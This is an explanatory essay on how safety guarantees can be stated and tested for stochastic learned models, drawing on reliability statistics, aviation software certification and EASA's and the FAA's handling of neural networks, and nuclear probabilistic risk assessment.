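# What a Safety Guarantee Could Mean for a Stochastic Learned Model

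## What a safety guarantee claims, and where chance enters a learned model

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will not fail in a specified way, or will fail no more often than a specified rate. Makers of aircraft and medical devices and operators of nuclear plants work mostly with rates, because they cannot promise that nothing will ever go wrong. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats perfect safety as a misconception. It defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when that risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have put all their chosen measures in place. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would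 fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

It is harder to give such a figure for a learned model. A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set using data rather than by a programmer. During training, an algorithm compares the function's outputs on example inputs with the outputs its makers want, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A neural network is a learned model built from layers of simple units. One network may learn to label pictures that contain a pedestrian. Another, called a language model, learns to predict the next word of a text and writes by repeating that prediction. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but no line of code specifies what the model does in a dangerous case, so an inspector cannot determine whether the system is safe by reading its code.

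In an invented example, a gas tank has a relief valve that must open when the pressure reaches 8 bar. A sensor reports the pressure as a number between 0.00 and 10.00. A neural network trained on human operators' past decisions turns each reading into probabilities for "open" and "stay shut", and a controller acts on them.

### Where the chance comes from

Some of the chance enters during training, because the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a random seed, the number that initializes the random-number generator. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how the seed affects safety. They trained two small language models further on harmless question-and-answer data, repeated every run with five seeds, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, with the same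 data and settings, a model trained with one seed fulfilled 73% of the requests and a model trained with another fulfilled 82%, though random word choice during the test widened that gap. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of models that differed only in seed. The predictions of larger models converged again late in training, while those of smaller models never did, and convergence was slower for rare words than for frequent ones. Evidence about safety therefore applies only to the particular set of weights that was tested. If the engineers retrain the tank's network, even on the same data, they have a new system and must test it again.

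Chance enters again when the model produces an output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely token; at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four modest-sized models, using four temperatures and five random seeds, and had another language model label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the twenty runs.

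Switching off sampling makes a controller's behaviour repeatable, but does not necessarily make it safe. Suppose that at a reading of 8.43, where leaving the valve shut is unsafe, the tank's network gives "stay shut" a probability of 0.6. A controller that samples will open the valve four times in ten, while one that always takes the likelier action will leave it shut every time.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether lowering the temperature, which makes sampling less random, makes a language model safer. In Larsen's tests, the models complied least often at the highest temperature, possibly because their answers had become too incoherent to help anyone. Fraser and colleagues' Llama models did more harm at the higher temperature, while their Mistral models showed no clear effect. All of the group's further-trained models scored well above the originals, even at temperature 0.

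Temperature 0 does not make a public service fully repeatable either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Small differences like this can change which token the model picks. Larsen still saw 5% to 12% of requests change label at temperature 0, though some of those changes were errors by the judging model.

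Even if all of this is removed, so that the weights are fixed and every input always gives the same output, the system still has a probability of failure, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and others recall software engineering colleagues who held that programs fail systematically and that a probability of failure was therefore meaningless. But "systematic" only means that a program which fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances return. The probability describes the uncertainty about when they will return.

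Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the idea a precise form. Let w(d) equal 1 if the program's output on input d is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the system fails when called upon once, is then

P(failure on demand) = Σ P(d) × w(d),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs and P(d) is how often each one turns up. If the network errs only at 8.43, and one pressure surge in 500 produces that reading, the valve fails on one surge in 500. In a plant whose surges never produce it, the same network never fails. The failure probability is a property of the program and its surroundings together.

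### Deterministic, probabilistic and conditional guarantees

A *deterministic guarantee* is a claim that a stated failure cannot occur for any input in a stated set. The tank's sensor can report only 1,001 values, so an engineer can run the network on all of them. If the network outputs "open" at each of the 201 readings from 8.00 to 10.00, the engineer can guarantee that it will never output "stay shut" in that range. Bishop and colleagues think systems small enough to test exhaustively are very rare. For some larger networks, mathematical proof can provide the same kind of guarantee over a bounded set of inputs.

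A *probabilistic guarantee* is a claim that a stated failure occurs with at most a stated probability, over a stated source of randomness. For the tank, such a guarantee could be that when the true pressure reaches 8 bar, the valve stays shut with probability at most 0.001. This covers more of what the owner cares about than the check of the 1,001 readings, which does not account for a sensor misreading or a valve sticking.

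A *conditional guarantee* is a deterministic or probabilistic claim that holds only if named assumptions hold. Suppose the network outputs "open" at every reading from 7.80 bar upwards. If the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar, the network will output "open" at every true pressure from 8 to 9.8 bar. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about the sensor.

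None of these claims means anything until its maker has filled in the particulars.

| | Deterministic | Probabilistic | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Network orders "stay shut" at 8.00 or above | Valve stays shut at a true pressure of 8 bar or more | Network orders "stay shut" at a true pressure of 8 bar or more |
| Inputs | All readings from 8.00 to 10.00 | Pressure surges as they occur in this plant | True pressures from 8 to 9.8 bar, sensor error at most 0.2 bar |
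| Source of randomness | None: fixed weights, no sampling | Arrival of surges, sensor noise, valve faults | None while the assumption holds |
| Period | Until someone changes the network | One surge | While the sensor stays within tolerance |
| Confidence level | Not applicable; the check itself must be correct | 95%, say, from testing | Not applicable to the proof; the evidence about the sensor may carry one |

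In practice, probabilistic guarantees carry conditions too. The figure of 0.001 holds next year only if next year's surges resemble those in the tests. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it received in training or testing, and it can invalidate a guarantee even if nobody changes the system.

The row for the failure is easy to fill in for a valve but harder for a learned model. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, records definitions of safety that range from a car never exceeding the speed limit to simply "bad things do not happen". The workshop's participants agreed that how harmful an action is depends on context: a robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill is worse in the home of someone who needs care. A specification states precisely which behaviour counts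 as safe. Without one, nobody can count failures or put a bound on them. According to the report, formal verification yields guarantees, but it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because those seldom have a mathematical form.

### How much testing a failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Choose a small number a, the risk of error that the tester will accept. If n is large enough that (1 − p)^n ≤ a, then a system with failure probability p or worse would get through all n tests at most a fraction a of the time. A tester who sees n passes and no failure can therefore claim a failure probability below p with confidence 1 − a. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p), and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

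n ≈ −ln(a) / p.

At 95% confidence a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is almost exactly 3, so the rule is 3/p. At 99% it is 4.6/p.

To claim that the tank's failure probability is at most 0.001 per surge, the tester needs about 3,000 surges without a failure at 95% confidence, or about 4,600 at 99%. If the tank fails once, the same claim at 95% takes about 4,740 surges in all, with no further failure.

Systems that run continuously have a failure rate per hour instead. The chance of surviving T hours at rate r is e^(−rT), which leads to the same rule with hours in place of tests. For one failure in a billion hours, the rate that aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. Testing alone cannot support a claim that strong. A single unit would need about 342,000 years, a thousand units running day and night would need 342 years, and any significant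 change to the design would mean restarting the test.

Even 3,000 tests without a failure prove nothing unless several conditions hold. Ladkin and Littlewood require the test inputs to have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in use, not merely a similar one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the critical function routinely fails. The operating records contain no such combination. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures that the records gave no warning of. Ladkin and Littlewood also require that testers detect every failure.

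That last requirement is a serious obstacle for language models, because the detector is usually another language model. Larsen used two such judges, which agreed on 89.1% of answers from the two models they both labelled, so at least one judge was wrong on roughly one answer in nine. Neither judge alone could certify a failure rate of one in a thousand.

The tester also has to draw from the right source of randomness. If the tester collects three thousand answers to a single request, the results show how output sampling affects that request but not others. If the tester instead draws three thousand requests from real use and has the model answer each once, the results support a bound that covers both the variation in requests and output sampling. Neither test covers the randomness of training, because all the answers come from one set of weights.

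### Probability is not confidence

The claim "failure probability below 0.001, with 95% confidence" contains two numbers that are easy to confuse. The 0.001 is an upper bound on the system's failure probability. The 95% is how often a test procedure of this kind gives a correct bound, not the probability that the system is safe.

Suppose every network a factory makes fails with probability 0.002, twice the permitted figure. An inspector runs 3,000 tests on each network and certifies those that pass without a failure. About one network in 400 will pass by chance. Every certificate the inspector issues is then false, even though the procedure is wrong in only about one inspection in 400, well within its 5% allowance.

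Turning the test result into a probability that the claim is true requires a view, held before the test, of how good the system was likely to be. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the condition holds, which makes sense only given such a prior view. Bishop and colleagues give the figure for 99% as 4,602 failure-free demands, which is the result if every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The two approaches give nearly the same result here, but completely different results in the factory, where the inspector could have known that all the networks were bad.

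### Small probabilities over many uses

If a system fails with probability p on each use and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A valve that fails with probability 0.001 on each surge has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 100 surges and a 63% chance in 1,000.

For a large online service that handles a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 expected failures every day, and the chance of a day without any is practically nil. To bring the chance of even one failure in a day down to 1%, the operator would need a failure probability of about one in 100 billion per query. By the testing rule, showing that would take 300 billion failure-free queries, or 300 days of the service's entire traffic, with a perfect detector checking every answer.

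The expected number of failures does not depend on whether failures are independent, but the formula for the probability of at least one failure does. Copies of one model share their weights, so an input that makes one copy fail makes them all fail. When several components fail together from a common cause, this is called correlated failure, and multiplying their individual failure probabilities does not give the probability that they all fail. Participants at the *Science of Safe AI* workshop contrasted one bad driver with a fleet of cars that all act unsafely because of the same fault. The average number of failures over a year may be the same in both cases, even if the number on the worst day is very different.

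### When the assumptions may be wrong

Conditional guarantees need one more step before anyone can rely on them. Let e be the bound on failure if the assumptions hold, and d the probability that they do not. Failure can happen in either case, so

P(failure) = P(failure | assumptions hold) × (1 − d) + P(failure | assumptions fail) × d.

The first conditional probability is at most e. The guarantee doesn't bound the second, so a cautious user must allow it to be 1. The total is then at most e(1 − d) + d, which is slightly less than e + d.

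For the tank, the proof shows that the network never gives a wrong order for readings from 7.80 upwards, so e = 0. If the sensor is out of tolerance on one surge in 500, d and the overall bound are both 0.002. The overall guarantee is then probabilistic, and weaker than the one 3,000 clean tests would support. A second sensor might improve it, but better proofs about the network will not, because e is already 0.

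Bishop and colleagues derive the same bound for an expert's doubt. An expert with confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y can rely outright only on a bound of x + y − xy. To rely on a bound of 0.001, an expert who claims 0.0001 must be 99.91% confident in that claim. An expert with 99% confidence in a claim of 0.0005 can rely only on a bound of 0.0105, about twenty times the claimed figure. Nearly all of that bound comes from the 1% doubt.

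Some of that severity is artificial, because the formula's worst case is a system that fails on every demand, and a few successes rule that out. After 50 failure-free demands, the expert's figure falls from 0.0105 to 0.000573. Further successes can never bring it below the original 0.0005 unless the expert also states a belief about smaller values, for instance that the system may have no faults.

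The effect of d over many surges also depends on what d represents. If the sensor misbehaves on one surge in 500, failures will be scattered over the years, and the chance of at least one will grow with each surge. If there is instead a 1-in-500 chance that the engineers misread the sensor's data sheet, then either there is no problem or every surge is dangerous, and d counts only once in the total, however many surges there are.

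The same reasoning undermines a risk estimate most when the estimate is tiny. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

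One in a thousand may be a fair guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. The paper cites an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. It also discusses a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York. In an argument of about 30 steps, physicists had bounded the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter at 2 in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but any observers must find themselves on a planet that has survived, however high the risk.

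Their repaired calculation, however, put the risk below one in a trillion per year, smaller than before. A flaw in a safety argument does not by itself imply danger. The risk depends on the probability of disaster given a flaw, and Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little basis for estimating it, so their revised figures are best read as illustrations. Despite this objection, there is a limit to what a calculation can establish. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist speaking of odds below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's accelerator near Geneva, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

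Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk is estimated at one in a billion, hidden errors could mean the true risk is much higher, but it can't be much lower. They propose using independent arguments to answer a harder objection, that every argument might be flawed and so no amount of work would ever suffice. If two safety arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. But if both rely on the same sensor data sheet, an error in it can make both unsound.

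## Aviation: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators accept failures that destroy an aircraft if they are rare enough. For large passenger aircraft, each type of failure this severe may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure by calculation for hardware but not for software, so regulators ask for a rigorous software development process instead.

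### Where the number comes from

Early airworthiness codes specified what designers had to build. One code required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. In the 1960s this approach became too restrictive, first for automatic landing systems and then for Concorde, because their parts depended on one another in so many ways (Vincent, 2021, *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*). Regulators began to set a required level of safety instead, and designers had to show by analysis and tests that an aircraft met it.

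They took the level from the accident record. In the 1970s, aircraft worldwide had roughly four accidents per million flight hours. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that made four per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do better, so they set a target of one per 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour, for all systems together. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. A failure condition is a defined effect on the aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control, whichever faults produce it. An equal share for each gives

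10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

The tenth and the hundred are round numbers, not measurements of any particular aircraft. A design with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, would carry three times the intended risk. A design that meets the limit can still have accidents. If all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours in total, a condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of accidents is ten.

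Regulators allow less severe failures to happen more often. The usual scale for large aeroplanes has five severity classes, and a failure's class normally determines the design assurance level, which is how rigorously regulators expect the parts responsible to be developed.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | A |
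| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; death or serious injury of a few occupants | 10^-7 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 10^-5 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 10^-3 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Vincent points out that an aircraft maker shows compliance once, at certification, and that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions behind these figures still hold during the aircraft's working life. Investigators may reopen the assessment after an accident. Vincent wants makers to keep testing it against the operating data that modern aircraft already produce.

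### Why software has no number

No maker can observe a part for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. In a fault tree, they start from the failure condition, identify the combinations of part failures that could cause it, and combine the parts' failure rates. Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two separate units fail in the same hour, and each fails with probability 10^-5 per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing control is 10^-10 per hour, which is within the limit. By the 3/p rule, a maker needs 300,000 failure-free hours to support the figure for one unit, and can collect them by running many copies.

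This method does not work for software. Hardware parts wear out at rates that testers can measure, but a program does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, and two computers running the same program have the same faults. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the prevailing aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and concentrate on finding and correcting development errors. Under the industry's recommended practice, fault trees leave out errors in conventional software.

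Because of this omission, a calculated 10^-9 is a guarantee only if the software is correct. The calculation does not estimate the additional risk that the software contains a dangerous fault.

A program has a failure probability because inputs that make it fail occur with some frequency, but that probability is hard to measure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing the measurement would take.

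### The testing that a billionth would need

Butler and Finelli took a requirement of 10^-9 for a 10-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure must then be

10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9) ≈ 10^10 hours.

Running more copies at once shortens the wait in proportion.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
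| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even the 114 years would produce only one failure, which is weak evidence about a rate. Bounding the rate at 95% confidence would take 30 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies. According to Butler and Finelli, the cost of fault-tolerant computers rarely allows more than ten to be tested at once.

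Reliability growth models seemed to offer a quicker way to estimate reliability. Testers run a program until it fails, correct the fault and start again, and the model extrapolates from the record of failures to the reliability of the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after one correction and on 0.08% after six. A straight line fitted the logarithms of the program's failure rates fairly well, and its slope implied that each correction cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

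At ten inputs a second, a 10-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so the target per input is about 2.8 × 10^-15. The fitted line falls below that after 23 corrections. But testers have to find the 23rd fault before they can correct it, and by then it would appear only about once in 10^14 inputs. Finding it at that rate would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a line fitted to a few early faults continues unchanged for another eleven orders of magnitude.

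Testing faster than real time helps only if the system seldom receives an input. If a system gets one input a day and testers need a tenth of a second for each, they could expect to reach the first failure in 1.3 years. Flight controls receive about ten inputs a second or more, which leaves almost no room for acceleration. Butler and Finelli also rejected having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, because nobody could test whether the versions fail independently at such low rates. They saw two unappealing options: relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up measuring.

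### Development rigour in place of measurement

Civil aviation judges software by how its maker develops and checks it, having given up on measuring the software's failure rate. DO-178, the guidance document for airborne software (current edition DO-178C, 2011), sets the objectives for this work. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code against the requirements. The work increases with the design assurance level, from E, which has no such objectives, to A. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own.

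If the process succeeds, the program meets its requirements. This does not guarantee that the aircraft is safe, because the requirements may be wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software responded to a false sensor reading as its designers had specified.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a more basic objection in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that the guidance asked for a tiny failure probability, conceded that nobody could prove it, and then accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification." Some readers called this description a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini held that society could decline to deploy systems that lacked such proof, deploy them with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. Setting a less strict requirement would be an open political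 decision about acceptable risk, and would not require anyone to claim more than the technical evidence could prove.

The practice can be defended on its record. Butler and Finelli warned that disasters would almost certainly become more frequent without a major change in methods, but airliner disasters have not. The fatality risk from all causes together is very low, so certified software cannot be causing many fatal accidents.

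This is good evidence about aviation as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any one program. If a program has flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure, the testing rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 3 × 10^-8 per hour at 95% confidence, which is thirty times the permitted rate. The record also does not show how much of the safety comes from DO-178 and how much from backup systems, cautious design and pilots, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if one of these changed.

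In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that the main message of their original paper was still valid twenty years after they submitted it. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment and the program that checks each answer then became the limiting factor. They were disappointed that the industry had collected so little evidence about which development practices work. For example, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

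Littlewood and Strigini also found that some people were using their argument for the opposite purpose, reasoning that DO-178 had been right to certify software without a demonstration because nobody can demonstrate 10^-9. They answered that the choice between two certification methods depends on which one leaves fewer accidents among the systems that pass, which is itself a question about probability.

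Littlewood and Strigini would put more weight on confidence if they rewrote the paper. Reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, so they support a probability that the program is perfect, not a failure rate above zero. An engineer might be 99% confident that a program has no dangerous fault and so will never fail dangerously, however long it flies. But there is a 1% chance that it has such a fault, in which case every aircraft in the fleet carries it and the evidence doesn't limit how often it will appear. Such confidence is meaningful, but it isn't the same as a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, and Littlewood and Strigini criticise standards that treat the two as interchangeable.

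Regulators and manufacturers also still dispute the link between rigour and numbers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) once proposed guidance that treated confidence in the development process as a safety objective, but withdrew the passage after some of those it consulted called the idea controversial.

### What regulators accept from learned components

Neural networks undermine the substitute as well. DO-178 relies on a chain from a written requirement to particular lines of code and the tests that exercise them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neural networks break this chain because the intended behaviour is implicit in the training data, and no engineer can trace a requirement to particular weights. Coverage measures also lose their value, because every input exercises every neuron to some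 degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends development rigour to the data and the training process. Developers must show that their data suit the intended conditions of use, test the model on independent data, and record how they produced each version. The network must stop learning before it enters service. Under its guidance of March 2024, EASA will initially accept a learned component only if it contains no items at levels A or B and was trained by supervised learning, in which the developers supply the correct answer for each training example. In effect, this keeps learned components out of functions whose failure could directly kill people. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to the shortage of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques.

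One of EASA's objectives requires developers to provide quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to build or test it. These bounds are probabilistic guarantees that hold only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the data. EASA has funded research on how to produce useful bounds. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 publication from the German Aerospace Center, still describes how to meet the agency's objectives as an open question, since EASA does not prescribe tools or processes.

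EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal also serves to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the proposal leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, with a second proposal to follow in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and said that AI cannot lower safety expectations.

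The agency has meanwhile proposed broadening its technical guidance. On 3 June 2026 it published proposed issue 3 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The earlier issues dealt with AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. The new one adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

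*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the opening chapters, describes another proposed change, which would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if a maker shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system could do by failing. The proposal would also give credit for accidents the system prevents. This makes sense if the maker can demonstrate the benefit, but EASA would be accepting weaker evidence about the system's own failures.

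The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. Its first notable case is a small neural network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so a wrong recommendation should have only minor consequences, and the function falls under level D. Collins and the FAA chose a modest application so that they could work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

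Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work), a record of where the training data came from and how the network was trained, and test results for accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses for novel certification questions. The network received no relaxation of the requirements for being only one part of a larger system. Cofer, one of the engineers who report the case, works for Collins, so their account is not independent.

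The case shows that a learned function can pass ordinary certification when a person can catch its errors before they affect the aircraft. It gives little support for certifying a network that flies the aircraft itself. The altitude adviser's safety depends largely on the pilot's ability to reject bad advice, and that protection is lost when the network acts on its own or pilots stop checking it.

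A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing a standard for learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the committee had scheduled the first release for mid-2026 and limited it to levels C and D because its members could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rules, and EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work does not list the standard. The FAA was concerned that the draft focused on the development process and included too little about the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the network they deploy, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

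### From an aircraft target to a classifier

Conventional software is assigned a design assurance level but no failure probability. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to require both for learned components. He shows how to derive a failure probability for a network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if they approach one. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a failed warning counts as minor, with a permitted probability of 10^-3 per flight hour.

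A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system. It allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to missing a sign. An average flight encounters two such signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

The network has more than one chance to see a sign. It examines 12 camera images during an approach, and a simple program confirms the sign if at least 6 of them produce a detection. The system therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on 7 or more images. If it fails on each image with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

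P(miss) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124, the result is almost exactly 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the chance of missing a sign down to about 1 in 20,000. A network that overlooks one image in ten can thus meet the aircraft-level target.

Developers still have to show that the network's error rate is low enough. To find the number of test images, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a measured average can stray from the true one:

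n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true error rate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 images. The images must be representative of real use and independent of each other, so twelve images from one approach to a sign do not count as twelve.

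The derivation has acknowledged gaps. It assumes a working camera and no misleading objects in view, and it ignores false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. The independence assumption is a more serious problem because consecutive images of the same sign look alike. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network sees the sign in either all 12 images or none, an error rate of 0.1 per image means missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowance.

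Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is legitimate for setting the requirements but not for verifying them, and that developers must test the complete system on realistic sequences. That seems right, provided they test the allowance for whole signs directly rather than inferring it from single images. By the 3/p rule, this would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, which is a large but feasible programme.

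For a catastrophic failure, the direct test is impractical. Suppose the same design had to miss no more than one sign in a billion. Assuming independence, a network that overlooks 2% of images would satisfy the formula, and that looks easy to achieve. Verifying the result without that assumption would take 3 billion approaches.

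## Nuclear power: protection systems and tolerable risk

Civil aviation does not assign software a failure probability, but nuclear engineers often need one. They calculate how often a reactor's core, which holds the fuel, will overheat and be damaged. The result depends partly on the system that shuts the reactor down, which may run on software. The plant must also keep cooling the fuel, because it still produces heat after shutdown.

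### From a power cut to a core-damage frequency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a calculation of reactor accident risk in 1975. Until then, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the risk of the most common reactor type. Designers instead made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and built several layers of protection against them, an approach called defence in depth.

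A probabilistic risk assessment begins with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and an estimate of how often each occurs. For each event, analysts draw a tree that branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. They take the failure probabilities from fault trees, as aircraft engineers do. Adding up all the paths that end in core damage gives

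core-damage frequency = Σ f(i) × P(barriers fail | event i),

where f(i) is the yearly frequency of event i.

In a hypothetical example, a plant loses grid power once in 20 years. All its diesel generators fail in one of every 1,000 such losses, and in one of every ten of those failures the staff cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of core damage from this path is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10^-6 per year. Twenty paths with the same frequency would bring the plant's total to 10^-4 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

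The failure probabilities are conditional on the initiating event, which matters when one event disables several barriers. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded the diesel generators. A failure probability of 0.001 estimated from ordinary power cuts would not have applied there. The guarantee therefore holds only if the analysts have listed every important event and accounted for what the barriers have in common.

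*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) surveys how countries use these calculations. A Level 1 assessment stops at core damage. Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and Level 3 to the effects on people and the environment. Most operating plants have Level 1 and Level 2 assessments, while Level 3 is less common.

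### How safe is safe enough in the United States

In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear plants and left regulators to decide what that meant. Pressure for a clearer standard grew after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

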